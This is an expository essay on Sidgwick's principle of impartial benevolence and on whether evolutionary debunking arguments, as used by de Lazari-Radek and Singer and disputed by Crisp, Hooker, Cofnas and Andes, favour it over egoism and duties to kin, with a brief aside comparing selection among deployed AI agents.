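# Impartial benevolence, evolutionary debunking and competition among AI agents

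## The principle of impartial benevolence and the evolutionary challenge to ethics

Impartial benevolence is the principle that one individual's good matters no more than any other's. It is central to utilitarian ethics, and its best-known statement comes from the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), who thought that careful reflection could show it to be true. Evolutionary theory casts doubt on this view, because natural selection shaped our capacity for reflection, and it favours ways of thinking that leave more descendants, whether or not they lead to true beliefs.

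Suppose a driver on an empty road in winter passes a stranger whose car has broken down. Stopping would take twenty minutes and might keep the stranger from freezing. The two will never meet again, and nobody else will know. The principle of impartial benevolence implies that the driver ought to stop, because the stranger's good counts as much as the driver's and the stranger stands to gain far more than the driver would lose. One question is why the driver should believe this. A second is whether drivers who act on it would last in a population where others drive on. Biologists treat the second question in terms of fitness, an organism's expected reproductive success, and selection, change in a population because some variants leave more copies than others. The same question arises for AI agents, since people copy and deploy some designs more than others.

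Two views compete with impartial benevolence. According to rational egoism, each agent has reason to promote only its own good, so the driver has a reason to stop only if stopping benefits him, for example by sparing him guilt. Partiality means giving extra weight to the interests of oneself and one's kin, friends or group. A partial driver may well stop for the stranger, but would sacrifice much more for a brother. Most everyday morality is partial in this sense.

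Much helping behaviour is not impartial. Kin altruism, or helping relatives, can spread by selection because relatives tend to carry the same genes, including any gene that inclines its bearer to help. Reciprocity, or helping those who have helped before or are likely to help in return, benefits the helper when the same parties keep meeting. Neither explains why the driver should stop, since the stranger is not a relative and will never return the favour.

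Impartial benevolence is also only part of utilitarianism. It requires an agent to weigh everyone's good equally but leaves open what that good is, as Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out in *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*, the collected chapter abstracts of their 2014 book on Sidgwick. Someone could accept the principle and hold that a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied desires, or knowledge, so utilitarians have to add a theory of the good. Sidgwick argued separately in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that only desirable states of consciousness are good in themselves, appealing to reflective intuition and a comparison of people's ordinary judgements.

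### Sidgwick's self-evident principles and the dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick used the term "method of ethics" to mean a rational procedure for deciding what one ought to do. He compared three methods, which were egoism, intuitionism and utilitarianism. He thought the rules of common-sense morality, such as the rule against lying, were too imprecise to base ethics on, so he looked for a few abstract, self-evident principles. A principle is self-evident if a person can see that it is true by understanding it and thinking it over, without deriving it from anything else.

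A feeling of certainty can mislead, so Sidgwick set tests. As Bart Schultz, in his review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, lists them, a principle that seems self-evident must be clear and precise, must withstand critical reflection, must be consistent with the other principles that pass, and must win the agreement of experts. De Lazari-Radek and Singer count three axioms that emerge:

- Justice: whatever a person judges right for himself, he implicitly judges right for all similar persons in similar circumstances.
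- Prudence: one should not prefer a smaller present good to a greater future good.
- Benevolence: a person must "regard the good of any other individual as much as his own". The exceptions are cases where the other's good is smaller on an impartial view, or where he is less able to know it or bring it about.

Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence rests on the further claims that nobody's good is more important than anybody else's from "the point of view of the Universe", and that a rational being must aim at good in general rather than at some part of it. In an unpublished draft, the philosopher Ben Davies (2015) argues that the axiom does not follow from these claims. Everyone's good would also be equally important if nobody's good had any objective importance, and then the instruction to aim at good in general would give no guidance about how to treat other people. Sidgwick therefore also needs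 the premise that each person's good has some positive value. The objection does not undermine the claim that nobody's good matters more than anybody else's, but it shows that this claim alone does not establish that the driver should stop.

Sidgwick's own worry was that egoism seemed as rational as benevolence, and the two can conflict. He called this the dualism of practical reason. Schultz points out that the axiom of prudence does not establish egoism, because a person can care equally about every stage of his life without thinking that only his life counts. But Sidgwick could not find a reason that would compel an egoist to give up egoism.

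In the last chapter of the *Methods*, Sidgwick reported that he saw the duty to promote universal good as clearly as any axiom of arithmetic or geometry, but had no such intuition that the universe rewards people for doing so. A just God would ensure that reward, making duty and self-interest always coincide, but he did not think that ethics alone gave grounds for believing in one. Without that link between duty and self-interest, he saw a contradiction in what seems reasonable. The contradiction usually matters little, because duty and self-interest mostly recommend the same act. When they conflict, he wrote, practical reason is "divided against itself" and stops being a motive on either side, so non-rational impulses decide what a person does.

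Suppose stopping on the winter road would put the driver's life at serious risk, and the stranded car holds a family of four. Benevolence favours stopping and egoism favours driving on. Sidgwick had no argument that either is mistaken. He considered postulating that virtue and self-interest coincide, because the natural sciences may also rest on assumptions that people accept only because their other beliefs would not be coherent without them. He left that question to general philosophy. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the origins of the two beliefs can settle the conflict in favour of impartiality.

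### Darwin's bees and debunking arguments

Darwin published *The Descent of Man* in 1871, three years before the *Methods* appeared. The historian Piers Hale writes in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* (2021) that Darwin meant to show that natural selection could account for even the noblest parts of human morality. Darwin proposed in the book that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came near the human level, but he did not expect that conscience to be the same as ours. If people grew up under the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and no one would interfere.

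Sidgwick replied in the journal the *Academy* in June 1872. He was sure that a "superior bee" "would aspire to a milder solution" to the problem of population. Darwin quoted this reply in a footnote to his second edition and doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. Darwin was citing what people have done, while Sidgwick's claim was about what a better reasoner would want, so the exchange left open whether reasoning can correct instinct. Another reader, Frances Power Cobbe, feared that general acceptance of Darwin's theory would bring about the end of human virtue. Darwin hoped that few people held their belief in virtue "on so weak a tenure".

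Philosophers now state the worry as an evolutionary debunking argument, which holds that a belief loses its justification if selection for fitness, not truth, produced it. Everyday beliefs can lose their justification in a similar way. Suppose a woman looks at the kitchen clock and believes that it is ten past four, and then her son tells her that the clock stopped last week. It may still be ten past four, but she no longer has a reason to think so until she checks her phone.

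Any argument of this type has two premises. The causal premise is that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that the process is not truth-tracking, meaning that it does not tend to produce the belief because the belief is true. If both premises hold and the believer has no independent support for the belief, it is no longer justified, though it may still be true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this limit in a passage that Schultz quotes, where they write that a non-truth-tracking origin would only "cast some doubt on" an intuition's reliability.

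Debunking arguments differ in scope, and global ones apply to moral or evaluative belief as a whole. Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), argues that selection would have led humans to believe in moral obligations whether or not any existed, so the belief is unjustified unless someone finds separate support for it. Sharon Street's argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) is equally broad, but she keeps the value judgements and rejects the realist account of what makes them true.

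Selective debunking arguments are meant to discredit some moral beliefs but not others. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people recoil from doing so, and Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene use selective arguments against that reaction. In a 2005 paper quoted in the lecture slides *Debunking Arguments*, Singer treats such intuitions as left over from our evolutionary history and doubts their authority. He thinks the judgement that one death is a lesser tragedy than five does not seem to be a product of that history.

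The same slides set out an objection from the philosopher Regina Rini. To claim that a psychological process fails to track moral truth, one must already assume something about what the moral truth is. That assumption also has a psychological cause, which a critic can question in the same way, and so on without end. Rini thinks global debunking avoids this regress because it does not try to exempt any moral belief. Her objection matters for the dualism because debunking egoism while keeping benevolence is selective.

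### Street's dilemma for moral realism

Street argues against realism about value, which includes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. She starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. She lists judgements that recur across times and cultures: that one's survival is worth promoting, that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, that people should return favours, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish the person who did it. Kin selection and reciprocal altruism predict most of these judgements. She then reverses each one, so that, for example, parents owe more to strangers than to their own children. Creatures who lived by the reversed judgements would leave few descendants, and no human culture has made them the core of its values.

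Street qualifies her premise by saying that evolution influenced human judgements indirectly. Animals can inherit basic tendencies, such as those that lead a bird to feed its chicks or a chimpanzee to return a favour, but not fully worded judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". Human judgements developed from such tendencies. Street grants that people can reflect on an evolved tendency and reject it. She also presents her evolutionary claims as partly speculative, so her conclusion holds only if they are roughly right.

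Realists must then either deny or assert a relation between selection and the independent truths about value they believe in.

A realist who denies any relation between natural selection and the truths about value has to treat selection as a distorting force. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Given the range of possible value judgements, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for the ones that favoured reproduction to also be true, so on this view most of our value judgements are probably wrong. The obvious reply is that we can correct by reflection what instinct got wrong, as Sidgwick's superior bee does. Street answers that reflection on values always tests some value judgements against others. If selection distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones we use as tests, so reflection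 gives us no independent check.

A realist who asserts a relation has to explain it, and the natural explanation is what Street calls the tracking account, on which our ancestors did better because they could perceive truths about value. Derek Parfit, whose work shaped much of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, had suggested that selection favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, much as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with the adaptive link account, on which value judgements spread because they linked circumstances to useful responses, as a reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling the hand away. A parent who judged that she should care for her children tended to care for them, so more of them survived, whether or not the judgement was true.

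Street argues that the adaptive link account is the better explanation on three counts:

- It is more economical, because it does without independent truths about value.
- It is clearer. A creature that fails to notice a fire may burn, but it is obscure what would happen to a creature that failed to notice an irreducible truth about value.
- It explains more. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Anyone who thinks that tendency mistaken cannot explain it by its truth, whereas it is easy to see how favouring likely relatives and likely reciprocators would have paid.

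Some realists identify facts about value with ordinary natural facts, since it is easier to explain how our ancestors could have perceived those. Street replies that these realists must still explain how evolved creatures came to pick out the right natural facts. She favors antirealism instead. If truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things, it is no coincidence that evolved attitudes roughly match those truths.

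Realists have resisted both horns. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Marc Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Knut Olav Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can accept one of the horns whether a particular normative claim is true or false.

Both replies defend realism in general. Impartial benevolence is a special case because the adaptive link account works best for partial judgements, which make up most of Street's list. A creature that gave strangers' children the same weight as its own would do better than one that preferred strangers' children, but worse than its partial neighbours. If selection does not explain why anyone believes in impartial benevolence, the causal premise of the debunking argument fails for that belief. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that Street is right about most moral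 beliefs, but defend impartial benevolence on this ground.

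## The argument that impartial benevolence comes from reason

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend one moral belief, impartial benevolence, against Street. They call it universal benevolence and think people grasp its truth by reasoning, much as they grasp truths of mathematics. They then use the same defence to settle Sidgwick's dualism. They revised the article two years later as chapter 7 of *The Point of View of the Universe*.

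De Lazari-Radek and Singer explain on their publisher's blog that Sidgwick did not think any theory about the origins of moral beliefs could discredit morality as a whole, because people would still have to decide what they ought to do. He did accept that the origin of a particular judgement might show that it is unlikely to be true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer take this further by separating evolved intuitions, which people have because they helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, from rational insights, which people have because they have understood something.

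Written out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. Natural selection explains most moral beliefs. It favoured them because they were useful, whether or not they were true.
2. A belief with that kind of origin is unreliable unless something else supports it.
3. Selection would not have favoured belief in impartial benevolence, because acting on it usually lowers fitness.
4. No other process that fails to track the truth plausibly explains the belief.
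5. Selection did favour a general capacity to reason, and this capacity includes the ability to grasp moral truths.
6. Careful thinkers who reflect on impartial benevolence find it self-evident.
7. So reason is the best explanation of the belief, and the belief is reliable (from 3, 4, 5 and 6).
8. Selection does explain why people are drawn to rational egoism and to the view that they owe more to their kin.
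9. So those two beliefs are unreliable (from 2 and 8), and the conflict between egoism and impartial benevolence goes in favour of impartial benevolence.

The words "whether or not they were true" in step 1 matter because selection presumably also explains why people can do arithmetic, yet this makes nobody doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, point out that an ability to add would not have helped our ancestors if it had given them wrong answers. A false moral belief, however, could be just as useful as a true one. Crisp (2025) explains in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that Singer and de Lazari-Radek agree with Sidgwick that a belief is not suspect merely because it has a cause. They add that a general attack on self-evident beliefs would defeat itself, because its own premises must rest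 on something self-evident.

### Why selection would not favour impartial benevolence

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours helping a relative. Let c be the number of offspring that the helper can expect to lose, b the number that the recipient can expect to gain, and r their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same copy of a given gene. A gene that inclines its bearer to help loses c through the helper and gains b through the recipient, but only if the recipient carries it too. So the gene spreads when

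r × b > c

Suppose that an act costs the helper 1 and gives the recipient 5.

| Recipient | r | r × b | Greater than the cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| First cousin | 0.125 | 0.625 | No |
| Stranger | about 0 | about 0 | No |

Selection favours the act for a sibling and opposes it for a cousin or a stranger. A benefit of 9 would be enough for selection to favour helping the cousin, since 0.125 × 9 is 1.125, but no benefit would be enough for a stranger, whose r is 0. If the same numbers measure how much better or worse off each party is, impartial benevolence favours the act in all three cases, because 5 is more than 1. It gives everyone the weight that Hamilton's rule gives to an identical twin. The two standards give different answers for the cousin, so selection can oppose impartially benevolent acts within a family as well as outside it.

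The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made the same calculation as a joke. Asked whether he would die to save his brother, he said no, but he would for "two of my brothers, or eight of my cousins". Singer and de Lazari-Radek note that these numbers only break even, since 2 × 0.5 and 8 × 0.125 both equal 1. Someone who followed the rule "propagate your genes" could make that sacrifice, but wouldn't have to unless it saved at least three brothers or nine cousins.

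For most of their history, humans and their primate ancestors lived in small groups, usually of no more than 200. Singer and de Lazari-Radek expect selection to produce concern for oneself, one's kin, partners in cooperation and other members of one's group, but not for outsiders who offer no prospect of cooperation. They argue that even a tendency to act for the good of the whole human species would fall short of the principle of impartial benevolence, which also covers members of other species, if those animals can have a good at all.

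All this concerns behaviour, but the argument is about a belief. A person who accepted impartial benevolence but never acted on it would not be disadvantaged by it, so step 3 requires the belief to influence what people do. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think it does. In a passage that Schultz quotes, they write that moral motivation "begins with the rational judgment that an act is right" and that a desire to do the act comes with the judgement.

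### The package claim

If belief in impartial benevolence lowers fitness, it is puzzling that anyone can hold it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer with the package claim, that evolution could not supply useful reasoning without also supplying the ability to grasp moral truths. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, quotes their suggestion that reason "comes as a package that could not be economically divided by evolutionary pressures". On this view, our ancestors could have had either a capacity that extends to advanced mathematics, physics and moral truth, or a much more limited one. The limited capacity would have spared them some beliefs that lowered their fitness, but they would have lost other, far more valuable abilities.

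Davies illustrates the comparison with Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Believing the theorem never helped anyone to survive. But the abilities a mathematician uses to follow the proof are probably the same ones people use to form complicated practical beliefs. Selection favoured those abilities for their practical uses, and belief in the theorem was a by-product.

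De Lazari-Radek and Singer take another example from Parfit. A hunter knows that the deer went either left or right at the fork, and that they did not go left. He benefits from concluding that they went right, but gains nothing more from believing that the argument gives him a decisive reason to accept that conclusion. This further belief is about what he ought to believe, and Parfit thinks that people can see that it is true even though natural selection did not favor believing it. If he is right, reason gives us some knowledge of what we ought to believe, and it may also give us some knowledge of what we ought to do.

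The claim depends on a broad idea of reason. For de Lazari-Radek and Singer, as Schultz quotes them, reason includes not only the ability to draw valid inferences but also the ability to reject "capricious or arbitrary grounds for drawing distinctions" and to understand self-evident moral truths. They rely on Parfit's imaginary man who does not care about pain if it will come on a future Tuesday. In a version by Street that Davies describes, a dentist offers the man an operation on Tuesday without anaesthetic or on Wednesday with it. He chooses Tuesday to avoid some minor inconvenience, although he knows he will be desperate to reschedule when Tuesday comes. He is choosing what he now prefers and has made no mistake in logic, yet his preference seems irrational, because the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a pain is. If people can use reason to criticise that preference, they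 can use it for more than finding ways to satisfy whatever desires they happen to have.

Singer had used a similar idea about reason in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), a book on ethics and sociobiology. He compared beginning to reason to stepping onto an escalator that leads upwards and out of sight. People who have to justify their conduct to their group cannot simply say that it suits them, so they look for reasons that others could accept. They can then ask why their own group's interests should count for more than those of outsiders, and then why only human interests should count. Singer had for years defended the view of his teacher R. M. Hare that moral judgements are prescriptions a person is willing to apply to everyone, but in his later work with de Lazari-Radek he adopted moral realism and argued that reasoning leads people to an independent moral truth.

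Street considered the possibility that our grasp of value is a by-product of some other capacity. Davies reports that she thought realists would then have to choose between two awkward claims. One is that the capacity included a basic ability to grasp truths about value, which she found implausible. The other is that a capacity selected for unrelated reasons happened to pick out those truths, which would be another coincidence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply by appealing to economy, as Street does. They argue that a general ability to reason is more likely to evolve than one that works only on questions whose answers aid survival, especially since those questions change over time. They add that Street never directly addresses the idea that grasping moral truths is an ordinary use of reason.

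This reply makes the argument depend on how the mind evolved. Evolution tends to proceed piecemeal, so it might have produced several separate kinds of reasoning and left out moral insight if that was a disadvantage. In a passage that Schultz quotes, they note that mathematical and deductive reasoning take place in different parts of the brain and may have had separate origins. Moral reasoning might be at least as distinct. They acknowledge that their argument would be undermined if researchers showed that reason is not a package of this kind. Hauskeller doubts that the package claim would be enough even if it were true, since it would explain how we could grasp moral truths but not show that we can.

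### Three conditions for trusting an intuition

The book adds a test of origins to Sidgwick's own tests for self-evidence. According to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, an intuition has the highest possible degree of reliability when it meets three conditions:

- **Reflection:** careful reflection leads to the conviction that it is self-evident.
- **Agreement:** other careful thinkers independently agree.
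- **Origin:** no plausible explanation presents it as the product of a process that is not truth-tracking.

Reflection alone does not clearly favor impartial benevolence over egoism, since Sidgwick thought hard about both and could reject neither. Parfit challenged egoists with an argument that resembles the Tuesday case. Egoists agree that the timing of a pain does not affect how bad it is, so they should explain why it matters who feels it. Parfit later decided that this argument had some force but was not decisive.

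Crisp, who had defended a version of the dualism in 2006, now also finds egoism less secure. He imagines visiting two distant planets. Rational beings on one sacrifice value for no reason. The beings on the other give up their own good for the sake of others and attach no importance to whose good it is. The beings who waste value seem to him easier to accuse of irrationality. He has also come to doubt that a self lasts through time, an idea on which egoism depends.

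Duties to kin are harder to judge by reflection. Sidgwick said it was "certainly not" self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others whose happiness depends on us equally. Crisp finds this claim remarkable and suspects that most rational people would disagree. De Lazari-Radek and Singer do not rule out such duties, which a utilitarian might defend on the ground, for instance, that children do best when their own parents look after them. They insist only that a strong feeling that a duty exists is not enough to justify it. Crisp agrees, but says a strong feeling is not enough to justify impartial benevolence either.

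As evidence of agreement on impartial benevolence, de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly base kindness on social roles or reciprocity, and that their principles are far from the abstract impartiality of utilitarians. An egoist could also appeal to these traditions, since many of them treat some self-love as reasonable or even required. They probably support duties to kin even more strongly, because an ethics based on roles gives parents and children special claims on each other. It is therefore hard to see how agreement could favour impartial benevolence over its rivals.

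The remaining condition concerns where each belief comes from. Hamilton's rule predicts that people will feel strongly bound to help close relatives, so the belief in special duties to kin fails this condition. The case against egoism is less direct. Singer and de Lazari-Radek grant that selection would not produce pure egoists, because an egoist who did not care about his siblings would refuse to die for three of them. But they argue that looking after oneself normally raises fitness. Someone who stays alive can have more children and help the relatives he already has, so even when his interests conflict with theirs, it may be unclear which choice would leave more copies of his genes. It is usually clear that a major sacrifice for a stranger would leave fewer.

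Critics dispute this contrast. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, holds that egoism is no more vulnerable to debunking than impartial benevolence, and Brad Hooker argues that selection cannot explain some parts of common-sense morality either. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, impartial benevolence meets the condition on origin, while egoism and common-sense morality do not. That would give impartial benevolence an advantage over egoism but would not refute egoism outright.

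### Settling the dualism

If selection explains the appeal of egoism and reason explains the appeal of impartial benevolence, the two sides of Sidgwick's dualism are no longer equally well supported. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that all reasons for action are impartial, so we always have most reason to do what is impartially best. Parfit calls this position impartial rationalism. On this view, the driver who could rescue a family of four only by risking his life would have most reason to stop if the expected good to the family outweighed the danger to him.

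Parfit preferred a compromise. He and Crisp think Sidgwick overlooked the possibility that self-interest and impartial benevolence both provide reasons, with sometimes one stronger and sometimes the other. In the book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer objected that this would undermine morality, because a person could act wrongly without going against any decisive reason. Crisp answered with a version in which impartial benevolence nearly always prevails. Self-interest prevails only when a person would have to make a huge sacrifice to give trivial benefits to very many people who are already much better off. In 2016, Singer and de Lazari-Radek conceded that such a view would do morality little harm and that their objection had been too sweeping. But they asked why, if both kinds of reason count, benevolence should have so much more weight.

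Parfit tests impartial rationalism with a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer, say thirty-five more years to your thirty. He thinks that you have a strong self-interested reason to save yourself and only a weak moral reason to save the stranger, since the outcome would be only slightly better. You would therefore have sufficient reason to save yourself, even if doing so was wrong. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that this description already assumes your point of view. They argue that the stranger has a self-interested reason to hope that you will save her, and that, from an impartial point of view, the reason to save the person with thirty-five years left is stronger than the reason to save the person with thirty.

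They also suspect that the example is persuasive partly because people confuse motivating reasons, which depend on what a person wants, with normative reasons, which do not. Most people in the water would want very badly to live, which explains what they would do but does not show what they have most reason to do.

Parfit points out that the partial standpoint is the one you actually occupy, and Singer and de Lazari-Radek admit that this makes it harder to say you should ignore it. They think the crucial question is which standpoint is more likely to be rational, and they rely on the debunking argument to answer it. They support the impartial standpoint with that argument and Parfit's own challenge to the egoist, and they think the only support for the partial standpoint is an appeal to the intuitions they have tried to debunk. Someone who rejects the debunking argument would not accept this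 comparison, since it treats the intuition about the shipwreck as discredited.

Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, observes that if the argument works, its consequences go beyond egoism, because it would also weaken the usual objections to utilitarianism. The objection that utilitarianism demands too much relies on a belief in special duties to relatives. The objection that it allows the punishment of innocent people relies on the belief that punishment should fall on the guilty, and the objection that it permits pushing a man off a footbridge relies on people's revulsion at the act. If selection produced those beliefs and reactions without regard to truth, they are poor evidence against utilitarianism. But utilitarians also need to know what is good for people, and Guy Kahane argues that the same reasoning would undermine the belief that pain is bad.

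By 2016, Singer and de Lazari-Radek described their case for impartial benevolence and against egoism as "persuasive but not decisive". Parfit also thought it had some force but was not decisive. Singer and de Lazari-Radek still held that impartial benevolence is less likely than egoism or partiality towards kin to come from a process that doesn't track truth. Crisp and Hooker reject this part of the argument.

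## Whether evolution could explain impartial benevolence after all

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's solution to the dualism works only if natural selection explains why people believe in egoism and in special duties to kin, and neither selection nor any similar process explains why they believe in impartial benevolence. Some critics argue that selection explains egoism and duties to kin less well than it seems to. Others argue that belief in impartial benevolence also has causes unconnected with its truth.

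### Whether selection favours egoism

Crisp accepts that selection would not produce belief in impartial benevolence, but he thinks it would not produce belief in egoism either. By Hamilton's rule, selection should produce something like kin altruism, in which people care a great deal about themselves and their relatives and much less about others. Neither egoism nor impartial benevolence fits this pattern, because egoists care only about themselves and impartially benevolent people care about everyone equally. If the poor fit protects impartial benevolence from debunking, it should protect egoism too.

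The philosopher Folke Tersman argued that selection favours self-concern and that this undermines the principle of self-interest. Crisp replies that the same reasoning would undermine benevolence, because selection would also give people some concern for others. Impartial benevolence could be an extension of that concern, just as egoism could be of self-concern.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer answered in their book that egoists behave much more like kin altruists than impartially benevolent people do. A long life, a mate, children, wealth and status all help people pass on their genes, and most egoists want these things anyway. Crisp then argued that ancestors who cared only about their own well-being would have had little reason to go through childbirth and years of raising children, and that a war of all against all would have ended the species. Impartially benevolent ancestors would have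 looked after their children, who were usually the people they could help most. Crisp concluded that benevolence would, if anything, have had more survival value than egoism.

In their 2016 reply, Singer and de Lazari-Radek said that this misdescribes egoists. Normal parents love their children, so an egoist who is a parent has reasons of his own to make sacrifices for them. Selection would not produce pure egoists, but Singer and de Lazari-Radek argued that egoism is closer than impartial benevolence to what selection favours, because self-interest normally raises fitness and sacrifices for strangers normally lower it.

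The two sides have different egoists in mind. Suppose again that an act of help reduces the helper's expected offspring by 1 and increases the recipient's by 5. Helping one's own child (relatedness 0.5) then gives a net gain of 1.5, and helping a stranger gives a net loss of 1. Crisp's egoist, who loves nobody, helps neither, so he gains and loses nothing. An impartially benevolent person helps both. For every two times his children need help, he ends up 1 ahead of this egoist if he meets two strangers in need, and 1 behind if he meets four. So Crisp could be right about small groups where most people in need were relatives. But an egoist who loves his children helps them and ignores the strangers, which is what selection favours.

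Singer and de Lazari-Radek are more convincing about how ordinary people behave. But the egoist in their reply behaves in ways that selection favours largely because he loves his children, and that love doesn't explain why anyone would conclude that only his own good gives him reasons to act. Self-concern explains this better, because a strong desire to survive could make egoism seem obviously true. People's concern for strangers is usually too weak to make impartial benevolence seem obviously true. The contrast therefore holds only as a matter of degree.

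Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, points out that an evolutionary explanation must be comparative. Selection can explain why egoistic behaviour would spread at the expense of utilitarian behaviour. But it should also favour people who put the survival and multiplication of their descendants before everything else over people who put themselves first. Hooker therefore sees no good evolutionary explanation of belief in egoism, although he doesn't find egoism convincing himself. His argument shows that egoism is not the best belief for reproduction, but a belief that develops from a useful desire need not be the best possible one.

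### Crisp's later doubts about egoism

In 2025, Crisp repeated that egoism can resist evolutionary debunking at least as well as impartial benevolence can. But he had come to doubt egoism for other reasons. He asks the reader to imagine two acts that involve the same injustice and differ only in how much happiness they produce. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the one that produces more. He then imagines two outcomes that differ only in whether he or another innocent person does better. Here he is less sure that he has a reason to favour himself, and more inclined to think that evolution explains why he seems to have one.

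His example of the two planets relies on the same contrast between wasting value and ignoring whose good is at stake. He thinks value is a more secure basis for rational judgement than identity.

Egoism also depends on a view of what makes someone the same person over time. Many philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that this consists in the continuity and connectedness of a person's experiences, without an underlying soul. Parfit thought that accepting such a view reduced the difference between his own life and the lives of others. Crisp sees no obvious reason why it should change an egoist's mind, since the egoist can still try to make his own series of experiences go as well as possible. He thinks a greater threat to egoism is the more radical view, which he associates with Buddhism, that there are only moments of consciousness and no lasting self. On that view, there can still be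 more or less well-being in the world, but it is hard to say whose good an egoist should promote.

These arguments support impartiality without relying on the claim that selection cannot explain it. Crisp grants that biological and cultural evolution produced both some benevolence and some self-interest. But his arguments support less than de Lazari-Radek and Singer need, because a reason to prefer more happiness when all else is equal is compatible with other reasons, including reasons to favour one's relatives and friends. He also expects that, in a world without selves, talk of events and their value would replace talk of actions and reasons. It would still be better if the stranger on the winter road survived, but it might no longer make sense to say that the driver ought to stop.

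### Whether selection explains duties to kin

Hooker also doubts that selection explains the ordinary belief in duties to relatives. He imagines Jack, who is too old to have more children and can help his very elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. Jack has made no relevant promises and is on good terms with both women. If his mother would benefit much more than his daughter or himself, Hooker thinks that Jack should help her, according to common-sense morality. Selection would presumably favour helping the daughter, who can still have children. In Hamilton's rule, b counts extra offspring, so it is close to zero for the mother however much the help improves her life.

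He generalises from such cases to the principle that, other things being equal, one should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one. Singer and de Lazari-Radek agree that selection does not readily explain this principle, but they take that as support for their view, because the principle follows from impartial benevolence. Impartial benevolence favours giving a large benefit to one person over a small benefit to another, whether or not either is a relative.

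Singer and de Lazari-Radek argue that Hooker would have to show that his example depends on kinship for it to count against them. He could add a stranger who would benefit even more than the elderly relative and claim that the relative should still come first. They suggest another explanation for that belief, which is that people learn morality from their parents and elders, most of whom are also parents and benefit if the young believe they owe more to their families.

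The reply succeeds against Hooker's original principle, since common-sense morality and impartial benevolence agree about it. The explanation of the amended principle is weaker. It appeals to the interests of the people who pass morality on, rather than to natural selection, and Singer and de Lazari-Radek offer no evidence that those interests produced the belief. If an explanation this speculative can discredit a duty to one's mother, a critic could try to discredit impartial benevolence in the same way.

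Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, questions even the standard explanation of duties to kin. Selection may have given each person an impulse to help his own relatives, or people who show signs of being relatives, such as having grown up with him. But the belief that everyone should help their own relatives needs further explanation. People can also have an impulse without morally approving of it. Street had suggested that if humans had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs fathered by their partner's previous mate, we would be more ready to accept the killing of other people's offspring. Cofnas replies that mothers, fathers and the children themselves would all object, so people might instead have come to believe that men should control the impulse. He cites tentative evidence that male chimpanzees routinely kill infants to make the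 mothers sexually receptive. Humans may have inherited a similar tendency, but no society tolerates acting on it.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises further empirical and theoretical doubts about the evolutionary hypotheses of Street and Joyce. These doubts are also a problem for de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who agree with Street that selection explains most moral beliefs. If selection does not explain the belief in duties to kin, impartial benevolence loses its advantage over that belief.

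### Andes on debunking both sides of the dualism

In *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, Andes (2019) argues that debunking arguments discredit either both egoism and utilitarianism or neither, so the dualism remains. To show that belief in benevolence is also vulnerable, he uses work by Greene and by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt thinks people usually react emotionally to a moral question and then look for reasons to support their reaction. His moral foundations theory traces these reactions to a few evolved concerns, including harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. If belief in impartial benevolence depends on an evolved concern about harm, reasoning alone did not produce it.

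A later article, *Out Of Their Depth?* (2023), discusses what Andes calls the "Garbage In, Garbage Out" problem, which is that even a perfectly rational person who starts from premises shaped by evolution will reach conclusions shaped by evolution. In a passage it quotes, de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that a debunked starting point cannot support "a more general or less arbitrary version of itself". But they deny that impartial benevolence has such a starting point, because Sidgwick found it self-evident in its own right.

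If Haidt is right, Sidgwick could have been mistaken about why he believed in impartial benevolence, since people who make up reasons for an emotional reaction may sincerely think those reasons convinced them. But moral foundations theory does not explain this belief in any detail. Cofnas points out that the theory identifies broad areas of concern and leaves the particular beliefs people form about them largely unexplained. Concern about harm may explain why a stranger's suffering upsets people, but not why anyone would think it matters exactly as much as their own child's.

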